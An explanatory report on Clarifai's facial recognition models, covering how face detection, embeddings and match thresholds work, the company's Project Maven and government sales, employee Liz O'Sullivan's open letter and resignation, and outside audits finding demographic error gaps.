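# Clarifai's facial recognition and its willingness to sell it to governments

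## What Clarifai's face models do and how they work

Clarifai is an American computer-vision company that makes software to recognise what is in photographs and video. Matthew Zeiler founded it in New York in 2013, after doctoral research on neural networks. It became known the same year through ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, where it took the top five places in image classification, according to Clarifai's *The Enterprise AI Platform*. For years its main product was a catalogue of pre-trained models, which are neural networks that its engineers had already fitted to large sets of example images. Customers' software sent a picture to these models over the internet through a programming interface and got back labels, coordinates or lists of numbers. In 2017 the company moved its government work to an office in Washington, and it took part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme.

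Clarifai has used "facial recognition" loosely. In Clarifai's *Facial Recognition 101*, Lambert Wixson, the company's head of applied machine learning, explains the term as detecting faces in camera images and comparing each one with a database of people to identify it. But Clarifai's sales brief *Facial Recognition* uses the term for locating faces and determining their attributes, which doesn't identify anyone. It therefore helps to distinguish three functions. Face detection finds the faces in an image. Recognition compares a face with other faces to determine whose it is. Demographic estimation assigns a face to an age band, a sex and a race. An agency could buy one of these without needing the others.

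### One photo, from camera to answer

Suppose a station camera takes a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, with one man's face in it. The detector runs first and returns only the face's location, as a box. Clarifai's first detector, released in alpha, gave the positions of each box's top-left and bottom-right corners on a scale from 0 to 1 (Clarifai, 2017). In this picture, corners at (0.30, 0.20) and (0.38, 0.325) mark a patch 80 pixels wide and 100 high.

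A face that the detector misses never reaches the later steps, so detection errors matter even to a buyer who only wants to identify people. According to the notes for Clarifai's *face-detection* model, it can mistake small objects for faces and performs worse when faces are heavily occluded. The notes also give its average precision on WiderFace, a public test set sorted by difficulty. This measure has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real faces and produces fewer false detections. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The model scored 85.2 on the easy images and 61.6 on the hard ones, which have small, blurred or half-hidden faces, as does much security footage.

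The software then cuts out the face and passes it to a second network, which turns it into a list of numbers called a face template, or embedding. The version documented in Clarifai's *face-identification-transfer-learn* has 512 numbers. Two photos of the same person should produce lists that are close together. A network of this kind learns its own features from pixels during training, and the individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could point to. Clarifai's marketing has simplified this by describing the comparison in terms of the distance between the eyes, the shape of the nose and the contour of the cheekbones.

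The system measures how close two templates are by subtracting one list from the other, number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If every template is first scaled to length 1, as is common, the result lies between 0 (identical) and 2. If the man's template is 0.7 from the stored template of person A, 1.2 from B's and 1.4 from C's, and the operator has set a threshold of 0.9, the system reports a match with A. With a threshold of 0.6, it would report no match for the same photo using the same model.

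A customer could build all of this without a large collection of photos, since one per person is enough to start. Clarifai's *Custom KNN Face Classifier* describes how to upload pictures, have the base model find the faces, label each face with a person's name or another tag, and classify new faces by a vote among the nearest stored templates. The walkthrough ends by printing a score beside each name, with no step for setting a cut-off. Outside a demonstration, this omission is serious because the classifier can give a stranger the name of whoever's stored face is nearest, so the customer has to decide which scores are too weak to count.

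Once a face has been cropped from the image, Clarifai's *Demographics* workflow sends it to three separate classifiers, which estimate age, sex and what the company calls "multi-culture". This doesn't require any stored faces, so it works just as well on someone whose photo is in no database.

### Verification, identification and the threshold

Verification compares two faces, such as a traveller's and the one in her passport photo, to decide whether they belong to the same person. Identification searches for one face among many stored templates, for example to find out whether a man is on a list. Both use the same distance and the same threshold. Both can also produce false matches, which treat two different people as the same person, and missed matches, which fail to connect two photos of one person.

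Raising the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones. In an invented example of ten comparisons, five are between photos of the same person, at distances 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and five are between photos of different people, at 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The system declares a match whenever the distance is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Missed matches (out of 5) | False matches (out of 5) |
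|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.15 | 0 | 2 |

The model rates one pair of strangers (0.8) as more alike than two of the genuine pairs, so no threshold gets all ten pairs right. A better model reduces this overlap between strangers and genuine pairs. The operator chooses where to set the threshold within the overlap, and the same threshold can give different false match rates for different groups of people.

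Choosing a threshold is harder for identification, because each search compares one face with many. Suppose the threshold allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons. That is strict for a passport check, where an impostor would have a one in 10,000 chance of passing. But if the same model searches a watchlist of 50,000 people at the same threshold, a traveller who isn't on the list will produce five false matches on average (50,000 × 1/10,000). To reduce this to one false match per 10,000 searches, the operator would need a threshold with a false match rate about 50,000 times lower, which would miss more true matches.

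Clarifai's published scores are of limited use to a buyer. For its 512-number model, Clarifai gives an accuracy of 0.995 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an old test set made up largely of press photos, and 0.924 on one-to-one comparisons in IJB-C, a harder set from a US intelligence research programme. If these are plain accuracy figures, the model gets 5 and 76 pairs wrong per 1,000, respectively. Clarifai's notes give no threshold for either figure and do not divide the errors into false matches and missed ones. Clarifai also warns that the model may do badly with extreme poses, occlusion or blur. A border agency could not work out from this how many impostors would get through, let alone how the model would perform when searching a large list.

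### How a network learns to tell faces apart

The usual account of training appears in the lawsuit that Jordan Stein, an Illinois user of the dating site OkCupid, brought over Clarifai's use of the site's photos as training data. Stein (2020), in *Class Action Complaint*, describes a method based on triplets. Each triplet has an anchor (a photo of some person), a positive (another photo of the same person) and a negative (a photo of someone else). The network computes a template for each, and training adjusts it so that the anchor moves closer to the positive and further from the negative. The standard way to write the penalty, or loss, is

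loss = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + margin)

where d(a,p) is the distance from anchor to positive and d(a,n) the distance from anchor to negative. The margin is a gap that the engineers demand between the two.

Suppose the margin is 0.3 and, early in training, the anchor lies 0.9 from the positive and 1.0 from the negative. The positive is already closer, but only by 0.1, so the loss is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.2. The training program calculates which small changes to the network's millions of internal weights would reduce the loss, and makes them. Some rounds later the distances are 0.7 and 1.1. Because 0.7 − 1.1 + 0.3 is below zero, the loss is zero, and this triplet no longer changes the weights. The same weights process every face, so the changes carry over to people outside the triplet, and after millions of repetitions the network can place faces that were not in its training data. A police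 force can therefore add a suspect to its list by storing one template, without retraining the network.

Stein says such training is "typically" done with triplets, but does not show that Clarifai used them. Clarifai's own notes on the 512-number model list a different method, ArcFace, with a margin of 0.2. According to Clarifai's *Visual Embedding*, ArcFace separates different people by angle. Every person in the training set gets a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the network must identify the person in a photo by picking the direction nearest to the photo's template. Each person's score is the cosine of the angle between their direction and the template, so a smaller angle gives a higher score.

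The margin deliberately makes this test harder. Suppose a photo's template lies 60 degrees from the correct person's direction, which gives a score of 0.50, and another person scores 0.40, so the network has identified the right person. ArcFace then adds the margin, 0.2 radians or about 11 degrees, to the correct person's angle only, which lowers that score to 0.32. That is below the other person's score, so the loss stays high and training keeps pulling the template towards the correct direction. *ArcFace ResNet50*, a model card from the open-source face-analysis toolkit Py-Feat, reports that this method clusters each person's templates more tightly across poses and expressions than triplet training did.

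Which of the two methods Clarifai used matters little in deciding whether to buy, because both produce templates and both need photos of many people, with many photos of each. The notes on the 512-number model list two public research collections, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, as its training data and don't mention OkCupid.

### The catalogue and the price

Clarifai added face models to its catalogue from early 2017 until at least the end of 2022. It released a face detector in February 2017. That August, Clarifai (2017) released its first Face Embedding model, which represents each face as 1,024 numbers, and pitched it to developers who wanted to sort portraits by likeness or build an app that tells people which parent they resemble. The company also supplied a celebrity model with a ready-made gallery of famous people. Clarifai's *Add AI to a Node.js Web App* uses this model to report which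 celebrity a user looks like, which is the same operation as a watchlist search.

Clarifai was selling a demographic model by 2018. In September 2020 it replaced a single model with three. Clarifai's *New Demographics Workflow for Age, Race and Gender Classification* (2020) gives one reason for the change: the risk of racial bias in a model trained mostly on white faces. The names of the new categories include the word "appearance", which is a fair caution because a classifier can judge only how someone looks.

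| Model | Output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | A box around each face | Alpha, February 2017 |
| Face Embedding | Template of 1,024 numbers | August 2017 |
| Age appearance | 0–2, 3–9, 10–19, then ten-year bands to 60–69, and 70+ | September 2020 |
| Gender appearance | Masculine, Feminine | September 2020 |
| Multicultural appearance | Middle Eastern, White, Black, Southern Eastern, Indian, East Asian, Latino Hispanic | September 2020 |
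| BlazeFace | A box around each face, fast enough for phones | December 2022 |
| face-identification-transfer-learn | Template of 512 numbers | Last updated August 2023 |

*Opinion and Order*, Judge Ellis's March 2021 ruling on Stein's suit, puts Clarifai's rate at $1.20 per 1,000 operations. (The ruling has "$1,000 operations", but its own sums show this is a misprint. Two Illinois customers used the demographic model up to 58 times and paid about seven cents, and 58 × $0.0012 is just under seven cents.) At that rate, running one model over a million faces costs $1,200. The figure comes from ordinary online sales, and a government contract may have had quite different terms. Still, it suggests that the price of the software would not have deterred an agency.

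Ordinary customers can probably no longer buy any of Clarifai's face models. In May 2026 Nebius (2026), an Amsterdam cloud-computing company, announced that Zeiler and Clarifai's core engineers were joining it and that it would license Clarifai's technology for running AI models efficiently. The licence excludes the older computer vision models and everything tied to Clarifai's US government and defence programmes. Zeiler confirmed both exclusions a week later in Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026). Neither company explained what would happen to the excluded technology.

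In *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026*, Raidová (2026) told customers of Ximilar, a Clarifai competitor, that all Clarifai services, including face detection, would end on 17 July 2026. She was promoting a competing product, and she wrongly wrote that Nebius was acquiring the whole portfolio. But she also gave exact dates for the end of sign-ups and payments, and a closure is consistent with the departure of the core team. The public catalogue has therefore probably been closed since July. It is not known whether any agency still runs the face models under an existing contract.

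### What a government would get

For a police force, detection is mainly a way to save time. It can pull every frame with a face out of a week of footage, or find the bystanders whose faces need blurring before a video goes to court. Identification is more useful because it lets police compare a still from a robbery with their custody photos. Clarifai's *Your First Visual Search App (~1 min)* shows that its search tool sorted stored images by their resemblance to the chosen face. Such a list always has someone at the top, even if the robber has never been arrested, so the top result can be a lead but not proof. Demographic estimation would let an officer filter the same footage for, say, men in their twenties who look Middle Eastern, without a name or custody photo. Of the three functions, it most directly sorts people by race.

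Clarifai openly marketed itself to investigators. On its website, it promised to "track and discover desired targets" in video and images a hundred times faster, and to secure access to schools and airports.

A border agency mostly wants verification, which compares a live face with a passport photo when the person is cooperating and the light is good. It may also check each arrival against a watchlist, which multiplies false matches because each face is compared with many others. Clarifai's age estimation is useless for checking whether people who say they are children are under 18, because its 10–19 band includes both minors and adults.

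An army would care where the software runs. Biometric Update's trade profile *Clarifai* lists public-sector customers and on-premise installation, which lets a buyer run the models on its own machines without sending images to the company. Detection would show that people are present, and identification could compare them with a list of wanted men. The face models would run into their documented limits with drone footage, where faces tend to be tiny, blurred and seen from above. The notes to Clarifai's *age-demographics-recognition* list problems below about 50 by 50 pixels. The models would be far better suited to a checkpoint, where a soldier can hold a camera a metre from someone's face.

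## Zeiler's case for selling to governments and the objections to it

In July 2019 the New York Times reported that Zeiler would sell Clarifai's face recognition to foreign governments, armed forces and police departments, "provided the circumstances were right". *Massive photo databases secretly gathered in US and Europe* (Reed, 2019) presents this sentence as a quotation from Zeiler, but the sentence refers to Clarifai in the third person, so it is probably the newspaper's paraphrase. Stein repeats the part about foreign governments in her complaint. Neither Reed nor Stein gives an example of circumstances that would be right or wrong.

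Zeiler came closest to an explanation in another remark to the same newspaper, when he said there had to be "some level of trust with tech companies like Clarifai". UNC Alumni, a University of North Carolina graduates' association, later quoted the remark. Zeiler was asking the public to rely on the company's judgement of each buyer, and much of the dispute is about whether that is reasonable.

### The argument for selling

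Zeiler made his fullest case for selling to governments when he defended Clarifai's work on Project Maven. The Pentagon created the programme in April 2017 to analyse drone video with computer vision, at first in the campaign against ISIS. Clarifai joined that summer and kept its involvement quiet. According to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, Amy Liu, an employee on the project, revealed the work to Wired in June 2018, and Zeiler defended it in a blog post the next day.

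In that post, Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), Zeiler wrote that the goal was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians. He added that Clarifai was supplying the same software any business could buy, and that the work would also help with disaster response and search and rescue. He went further in an early 2019 NPR interview, carried by KQED as *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, arguing that better software would reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate. He said that in the worst case the target might be a person, but often it would be a weapons cache or a bridge. He also said that countries like China were already working on such weapons.

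This argument is serious because armies will go on choosing targets whether or not Clarifai sells them software, and people who watch hours of drone video miss things. If software catches some of those mistakes, people could die because a company refused to supply it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who had serious ethical concerns about Maven, accepted in the same NPR report that computer vision could be more accurate than people. A refusal also might not deprive the Pentagon of anything. Google did not renew its Maven contract after several thousand employees protested, and Sean Alger, whom Clarifai had hired to run its government business, told Bloomberg that Google's withdrawal could only improve his chances. A defender could add that elected officials have a better claim than a start-up's engineers to decide how a democracy fights.

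But Zeiler gave no numbers to support his claim about accuracy. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran Clarifai's data operations until she resigned over its military work, told Angwin (2021) that she had never seen evidence that computers were better than people at identifying human qualities. She also raised the problem of scale. If software cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 10% to 5%, but makes strikes so cheap that an army carries out 1,000 instead of 100, the number that hit the wrong target rises from 10 to 50.

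Zeiler's best example of using face recognition to find a person was a stolen child. He asked Bloomberg whether a parent whose child had vanished from a grocery store would want the best technology or the manual methods of the 1970s and 80s. The example is good because the parents can supply a photo and an officer can usually check a wrong lead quickly. But a security ministry could use the same software to look for a dissident by storing a different face template. Zeiler's example justifies one use of face recognition, while his 2019 statement was about which buyers could have it, and a buyer can use it in many ways.

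### What Clarifai offered and what it sold

Clarifai tried to sell face recognition to the police. Its brochure for police forces, *Law Enforcement Solutions* (2020), offered to cut a two-hour manual video search for a suspect to between two and five minutes. Elsewhere the brochure gives the time as 20 minutes, and it reports no test to support either figure. Clarifai's *Law Enforcement* (2020), for federal agencies, offered to "filter and verify suspects at scale", and its *Cell Phone Forensics* (2020) was for investigators who search the photos and videos on phones.

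All three brochures are on the website of DLT, which resells software to American government bodies. DLT also lists four purchasing agreements through which agencies could order Clarifai's products, including one open to states. These show that an agency could easily buy face recognition, but they don't show that any agency did.

The best evidence of an actual sale comes from Maven. In *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, written for Tech Inquiry, a group that tracks government contracts, Poulson (2021) examined US government records of payments to subcontractors. He found that ECS Federal, the main contractor on several Maven contracts, had paid Clarifai more than $25 million. Microsoft, the largest subcontractor, received $31.6 million. The descriptions of Clarifai's work include "Development of Facial Recognition", a filter for explicit images, and analysis of satellite pictures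 and of video on classified networks. Facial recognition therefore accounts for only some of the money, and Poulson gives no separate figure for it.

Poulson (2022), in *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven*, places the face recognition under a contract codenamed Kubera, which the Pentagon issued between September 2018 and February 2020, after Zeiler's blog post. The word "development" suggests that Clarifai was by then doing more than supplying its standard product. Clarifai's (2020) press release about an aircraft-maintenance grant supports Poulson's finding. It lists facial recognition among the products that the company provided to the Defense Department, along with face clustering, which groups pictures by person without needing names.

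Clarifai sold the US military face recognition, or at least the work of developing it, but it is much less clear how the military used it. Drone video is an unlikely use, because O'Sullivan told Angwin that the pictures were small and extremely low-resolution. Kubera also covered AI for "captured enemy materials", presumably including phones and laptops full of ordinary photos. Those would suit Clarifai's models far better, and the phone-forensics brochure offered investigators much the same service. But this is a guess based on the contract's scope, and no public account describes a search, an arrest or a strike that relied on Clarifai's face models.

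There is less evidence that other federal agencies bought Clarifai's facial recognition. Clarifai's government page, *AI for Military, Civilian, Intelligence, and State Agencies*, lists as customers the Joint Special Operations Command, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The page advertises facial recognition as one of many tools, but Clarifai did not specify which agency had bought what. HigherGov (2026) lists a more recent contract, a March 2026 Air Force Research Laboratory award of up to $1.25 million, but it does not appear to involve facial recognition.

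No public record names a police force or a foreign government as a buyer of Clarifai's face recognition. Some journalists have nevertheless treated police use as fact. In *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*, LaFave (2026) describes a tool that police and governments around the world actively use. Her only support is Zeiler's 2019 statement that he would sell to them, which does not show that any police force uses it.

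The lack of a record is weak evidence that no sale took place. Federal spending data would not normally show a city police department's purchases, and the federal records have gaps. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reported that the Pentagon had removed the public records of about $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, on grounds of national security. One was a $142 million Maven contract on which Clarifai had been a subcontractor.

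### The open letter

About ten people at Clarifai worked on Maven, in a windowless room with covered glass doors. Zeiler told NPR that he had briefed everyone he asked to join, and that they knew what the project was before they wrote any code. But three former employees told Bloomberg that he did not fully explain it at first, even to those working on it. Zeiler wrote in his blog post that he had described the project to the rest of the company as a "government initiative", so many of them may not have known that the customer was the military. Two people asked to leave the project, and Clarifai moved them to other work.

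On 16 January 2019 O'Sullivan sent Zeiler and the whole staff an open letter on behalf of a group of employees, which Stein quotes at length. O'Sullivan wrote that executives had given her "mixed messages" about ethics in face recognition, and that the company's values seemed to change every day. New executives had indicated that they would consider any project "if the price is right". She called mass surveillance, social credit scoring and political oppression "terrifying" uses of the face recognition product, and added autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Some executives had told colleagues privately that Clarifai could build those too. She also mentioned that the company had nearly released a version of the product that made 10% more errors on people with dark skin.

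Most of this is one side's account of private conversations, excerpted by lawyers who were suing Clarifai. Still, O'Sullivan was writing to colleagues who could have contradicted her, and four former employees had already complained to Bloomberg that Zeiler was not candid. The remark about price is the hardest to assess, because she gave no name or project.

The letter asked Zeiler for several promises:

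- to vet every military contract, so that Clarifai's work did not end up in autonomous weapons;
- to sign a public pledge never to work on such weapons;
- never to sell face recognition to a totalitarian or otherwise oppressive government, for any purpose;
- to check every algorithm for racial, age, gender and disability bias;
- never to use illegally obtained or "ethically dubious" data.

O'Sullivan also referred to a "change in plan" for a board ethics committee. Zeiler had told Bloomberg in 2018 that Clarifai had spent several months developing an ethics department. According to Stein, the company had originally chosen O'Sullivan as an ethics adviser. Stein's excerpts do not include an explanation of the change, and there is no public sign that a committee ever reviewed a sale.

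A request made that same month prompted the promise about data. O'Sullivan wrote that someone had asked staff to download footage from Insecam, a website that shows live pictures from unsecured cameras. The cameras' owners had not consented, and the people in view could hardly have done so. She described a few other sources as "sketchy at best", and repeated a rumour that photos used to build Clarifai's general model had been stolen from a stock-photo site.

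The rumour deserves little weight, but O'Sullivan managed data collection and was well placed to know about the Insecam request. The outcome of that request is unknown. Stein records no answer from Zeiler about it, and O'Sullivan did not return to it in her later essays or in her interviews with NPR and Angwin. The letter is evidence that someone made the request, but not that Clarifai collected the footage or trained a model on it.

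### Zeiler's reply and O'Sullivan's resignation

Zeiler answered at a company-wide meeting about a week later. According to Stein, he announced that autonomous weapons would use Clarifai's facial recognition technology. O'Sullivan doesn't have him mentioning facial recognition in either of her own accounts. She told NPR that he had described "our technology" as likely to end up in weapons, including autonomous ones. In *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, she wrote that he was "totally willing" to sell autonomous weapons technology to the US government.

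Zeiler did not dispute the version she gave NPR. He said that Clarifai would not build missiles but that its technology would be useful for them, and he expected it to reach autonomous weapons through the Pentagon and other contractors. The rest of Stein's account follows this interview almost word for word, so her lawyers may have taken the passage from NPR and added the reference to face recognition themselves. The NPR version is therefore the safest guide to the meeting, and it indicates that Zeiler was prepared to accept the use of Clarifai's technology in weapons.

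O'Sullivan resigned the next day. She later told Angwin that she had left because the company refused to sign the pledge on autonomous weapons. Possible sales to police or foreign governments were only part of her letter and not the reason she gave for leaving, although news stories sometimes confuse her protest with the later controversy over face recognition.

### The civil-liberties objections

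The ACLU published O'Sullivan's essay in March 2019, but the views are hers. The essay names Clarifai, though it is mostly about weapons. She raised face recognition by asking readers to imagine a drone that scans their face in the street and decides whether they live. She acknowledged that Maven might only be "counting things", as the Pentagon claimed, or might be a targeting system, and argued that a tech worker had no way to tell which.

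She later became the first technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a watchdog group. S.T.O.P. has also republished her NBC opinion piece, *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*. It too names Clarifai, as her former employer, and argues for an international ban on autonomous weapons, but it does not discuss the sale of face recognition.

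In an interview with UNC Alumni, she made her case against face recognition, speaking about the technology in general. She called it "biometric ID at a distance" and said that anyone with a clear enough camera could in theory track anybody, anywhere, and that no federal law limited when. She named it as one of the driving forces behind the internment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, similarly argues in *Face Recognition* that the technology adds to the mass surveillance of communities that the police have historically treated unfairly, and that authorities have used it against people engaged in protected speech. Its criticism isn't directed at Clarifai.

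None of these groups seems to have published a position of its own on Clarifai's face product, but their general objection applies to it because Clarifai's models can search for anyone whose photo the operator has. Zeiler's main argument, that military AI would make fewer mistakes, doesn't answer this objection. A government that wants to identify everyone at a demonstration would do more harm with a model that made no mistakes.

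### Case-by-case judgement or fixed limits

In his 2018 post Zeiler promised to "continually evaluate our role in all projects". Judging each project separately can preserve good uses that a fixed limit would rule out. A company could help a police force look for missing children but refuse to let it track crowds, while a ban on police customers would prevent both. Amazon imposed such a ban on its face recognition product, Rekognition, in June 2020. Police Magazine's *AI-Powered Facial Recognition* objected that some officers had been using it to solve major felonies.

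But Clarifai could evaluate a project continually only if it knew what the customer was doing, and its government business made that difficult. Zeiler wrote in the same post that government customers did not use Clarifai's infrastructure. Clarifai would not see any searches run on a customer's own machines, which might have no outside connection. On Maven, Clarifai worked for the Pentagon through another contractor, and the work was secret. In a passage of her letter that UNC Alumni quotes, O'Sullivan asked whether any private company could know if the military would combine its object recognition with drones able to kill without a human decision. Zeiler expected the technology to reach autonomous weapons through other contractors, which comes close to conceding her point.

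The people deciding whether to sell to governments also had a strong financial interest in doing so. Liu said the first Maven contract was worth $7 million for six months, and Clarifai declined to comment on the figure. Three people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that it was much larger than any of the company's commercial deals, and sales had been slow in 2017. Zeiler said that government work could grow faster than the commercial side. This doesn't prove that he judged badly, but it is a good reason not to leave the decision to him alone.

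Clarifai's history is also a reason for fixed limits. Some years before Maven, its staff discussed two controversial kinds of customer, pornography companies and the military. According to three people who knew of the conversation, the company decided to avoid both. In 2018 it was still turning down pornography companies, but it had taken the Pentagon's contract without reopening the discussion. Zeiler said he had never ruled out military work. If he is right, the staff had mistaken a passing preference for a rule, and a written, published rule would have prevented the misunderstanding.

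Fixed limits also have problems. Someone must decide which governments are "oppressive", and the excerpts from the letter include no test for this. A company could tie its rule to an independent ranking of political freedom so that its sales staff didn't decide, but a government can become oppressive after it has installed the software. The rule also wouldn't cover abuses by a democracy's own police or army. And a company can drop its rule at any time, or no longer be around to enforce it. Zeiler and Clarifai's core engineers left for Nebius in 2026, so it isn't clear who, if anyone, still evaluates the projects he promised to keep under review.

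Laws avoid some of these weaknesses. O'Sullivan pointed to San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, which had banned or restricted public bodies' use of face recognition. Such a ban binds the buyer whichever company is selling, so it also addresses Alger's point that one company's withdrawal only helps its competitors. But a city's ban does not bind the Pentagon or a foreign interior ministry.

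On balance, the critics have the stronger argument. A seller can turn away an obviously bad customer before signing, but it cannot supervise software it cannot see, and Clarifai would lose little by firmly ruling out sales to oppressive governments if it had no such customers anyway. Outside review is the stronger safeguard for military and police sales at home, where a total ban would give up real benefits. The reviewers would need security clearance to read contracts like Kubera, the power to stop a sale, and access to the customer's record of searches. Zeiler's promise to keep evaluating Clarifai's projects included none of these.

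## Whether the models make more errors on some groups

O'Sullivan wrote in her open letter that Clarifai "very nearly" released face recognition with "10% more errors" on people with dark skin. The claim is valuable because it came from inside the company, but it is hard to interpret. She did not describe the test photos, give the error rate for everyone else, or specify whether the errors were false matches or missed ones. She wrote of errors "when predicting", but Clarifai used "predict" for a request to any of its models, so the word doesn't show which kind of error she meant.

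The 10% is also ambiguous, because O'Sullivan could have meant a tenth more errors or ten percentage points more. If the model got 5% of light-skinned faces wrong, the rate for dark-skinned faces would be 5.5% on the first reading and 15% on the second. In a test with 1,000 photos of each group, the first reading would mean 5 extra errors, which could easily be chance, and the second would mean 100, too many to be chance.

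### Who would be mistaken for a criminal

O'Sullivan then argued that if Clarifai had sold this version to a government for security, dark-skinned people would have been "disproportionately mistaken for criminals", as Stein quotes her. That follows only if the extra errors were false matches. If they were missed matches, the system would more often have failed to recognise dark-skinned people who were on a watchlist. Missed matches cause harm in other settings, such as a passport gate, where a traveller whom the system fails to match to her own photo has to explain herself to an officer.

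The two kinds of error also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the US standards agency's face recognition tests, attributes missed matches largely to poor photos, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, so better lighting at a checkpoint would do little to reduce those differences. They can arise when the training data contains too few people from one group.

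If the errors were false matches, even a small gap could matter in a crowd. Suppose cameras in a station check 100,000 passers-by against a watchlist. Half are light-skinned, half are dark-skinned, and none is on the list. The system wrongly flags one light-skinned person in 1,000, which makes 50 people. The number of dark-skinned people it flags depends on the gap:

| Chance of a false match for each dark-skinned passer-by | Dark-skinned people the system wrongly flags (out of 50,000) |
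|---|---|
| 0.10%, the same as for light-skinned people | 50 |
| 0.11%, a tenth higher | 55 |
| 0.20%, twice as high | 100 |
| 10.10%, ten percentage points higher | 5,050 |

If the error rate for dark-skinned people were a tenth of a percentage point higher, guards would wrongly stop twice as many of them, 100 instead of 50. An increase of 10% in the number of errors would add only five people. A gap of ten percentage points would make the system useless, since it would wrongly flag about one dark-skinned passer-by in ten, and it's hard to believe that Clarifai nearly released such a system.

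Each group's chance of a false match also depends on who is on the watchlist. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model only confuses people of the same skin tone, and does so for one pair in 100,000 among light-skinned people and two among dark-skinned people. On a list of 1,000 names, 800 of them light-skinned people, a light-skinned passer-by has about a 0.8% chance of a false match and a dark-skinned one 0.4%, even though the model is worse on dark skin. If 800 of the names belong to dark-skinned people instead, the chances become 0.2% and 1.6%. NIST warns that searching a list magnifies a gap when both the list and the people searched include the affected group. A police force that has arrested Black people disproportionately would have such a list.

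In Clarifai's defence, somebody caught the fault before release. The company had also told Fast Company as early as May 2017 that its new face recognition technology would not be racist. Fast Company's *Train your own AI—and learn how to prevent bias—at Clarifai* (2017) advertised an October session where Zeiler would help visitors train a system and try to keep bias out of it. But the promise and the session don't show that error rates were equal, and "very nearly" suggests that the check came late. O'Sullivan's letter also implied that bias testing at Clarifai was still "an ad hoc afterthought".

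### What outside tests found

The outside test closest to her claim dates from October 2019. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran the commercial services of Clarifai, Amazon and Microsoft on photos of 80 celebrities, with 20 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. They chose 20 photos of each person, half of them smiling. No earlier audit they knew of had included Clarifai.

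| Task | Clarifai's accuracy | Clarifai's gap, lighter minus darker (points) | Amazon's gap | Microsoft's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the celebrity | 95.0% | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Classifying sex | 86.0% | 11.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Estimating age, to within eight years | 55.2% | 1.0 | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| Detecting the face | 99.3% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

The naming task matters most here because it is a form of identification. Clarifai's model averaged 95% accuracy on it, with a gap of 7.5 points between lighter and darker faces. With equal numbers of each, that means it got about 1.25% of the lighter faces wrong and 8.75% of the darker ones, or seven times as many. In classifying sex, Clarifai's gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 19.1 points, while Amazon and Microsoft each had a gap of half a point or less between their best and worst groups.

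Those two companies had already released new versions after public audits of their sex classification. On age they did far worse than Clarifai, with gaps of about 29 points between their best and worst groups. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test. If so, Clarifai's poor result on sex may reflect a lack of outside scrutiny more than unusual carelessness, but its assurances about untested models would deserve little trust.

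The audit covered only 40 darker-skinned people, and its groups differed in age, with lighter-skinned women averaging 32 and darker-skinned men 41. The published figures for naming people also conflict. One puts lighter-skinned men first and darker-skinned women last, 10.5 points apart, while another puts women slightly ahead of men overall, and both can't be true of a balanced set. The audit also tested the model on famous people it was built to name, so it did not measure how often the model would match a stranger to someone on a list. It is still much better evidence of unequal recognition than the letter, because the test set, the task and the size of the gap are public.

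The errors varied by gender identity as well as skin tone. For *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) collected 2,450 Instagram photos that people had posted with a hashtag for their own gender, 350 for each of seven hashtags. They included Clarifai partly because of its government contracts. Its model correctly classified the gender in 98.3% of the photos tagged as men and 95.1% of those tagged as women, but only 76.0% for trans men and 77.4% for trans women. For trans women, the average across Clarifai, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft was 87.3%, and Clarifai scored lowest. The researchers had excluded blurred, filtered and half-hidden faces, so security footage would probably produce more errors.

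Other researchers have tested Clarifai's general image tagger, which assigns words to pictures and is separate from the face models. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) gave it 597 studio portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. Their statistical model implies that the tagger used the right gender words for about 78% of the Asian people and 60% of the Black people. The tagger also attached "intelligence" to 55 portraits, 53 of which showed men. These results don't measure how well Clarifai matches faces, but lighting and clothing are unlikely to explain the differences because the portraits were controlled.

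O'Sullivan had also asked for checks on disability. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) compared labels for people with and without the condition. It found no significant difference in the labelling models it covered, including Clarifai's, but it did find large differences between men and women.

### Clarifai's rebuilt demographic model

Clarifai replaced its demographic model in September 2020, seven months after Raji and colleagues presented the results of their audit. It rebuilt the race model on a new dataset with a more even balance of racial groups. This was a sensible method, whether or not the audit prompted it, because a network trained on more examples of a group usually gets better at telling its members apart.

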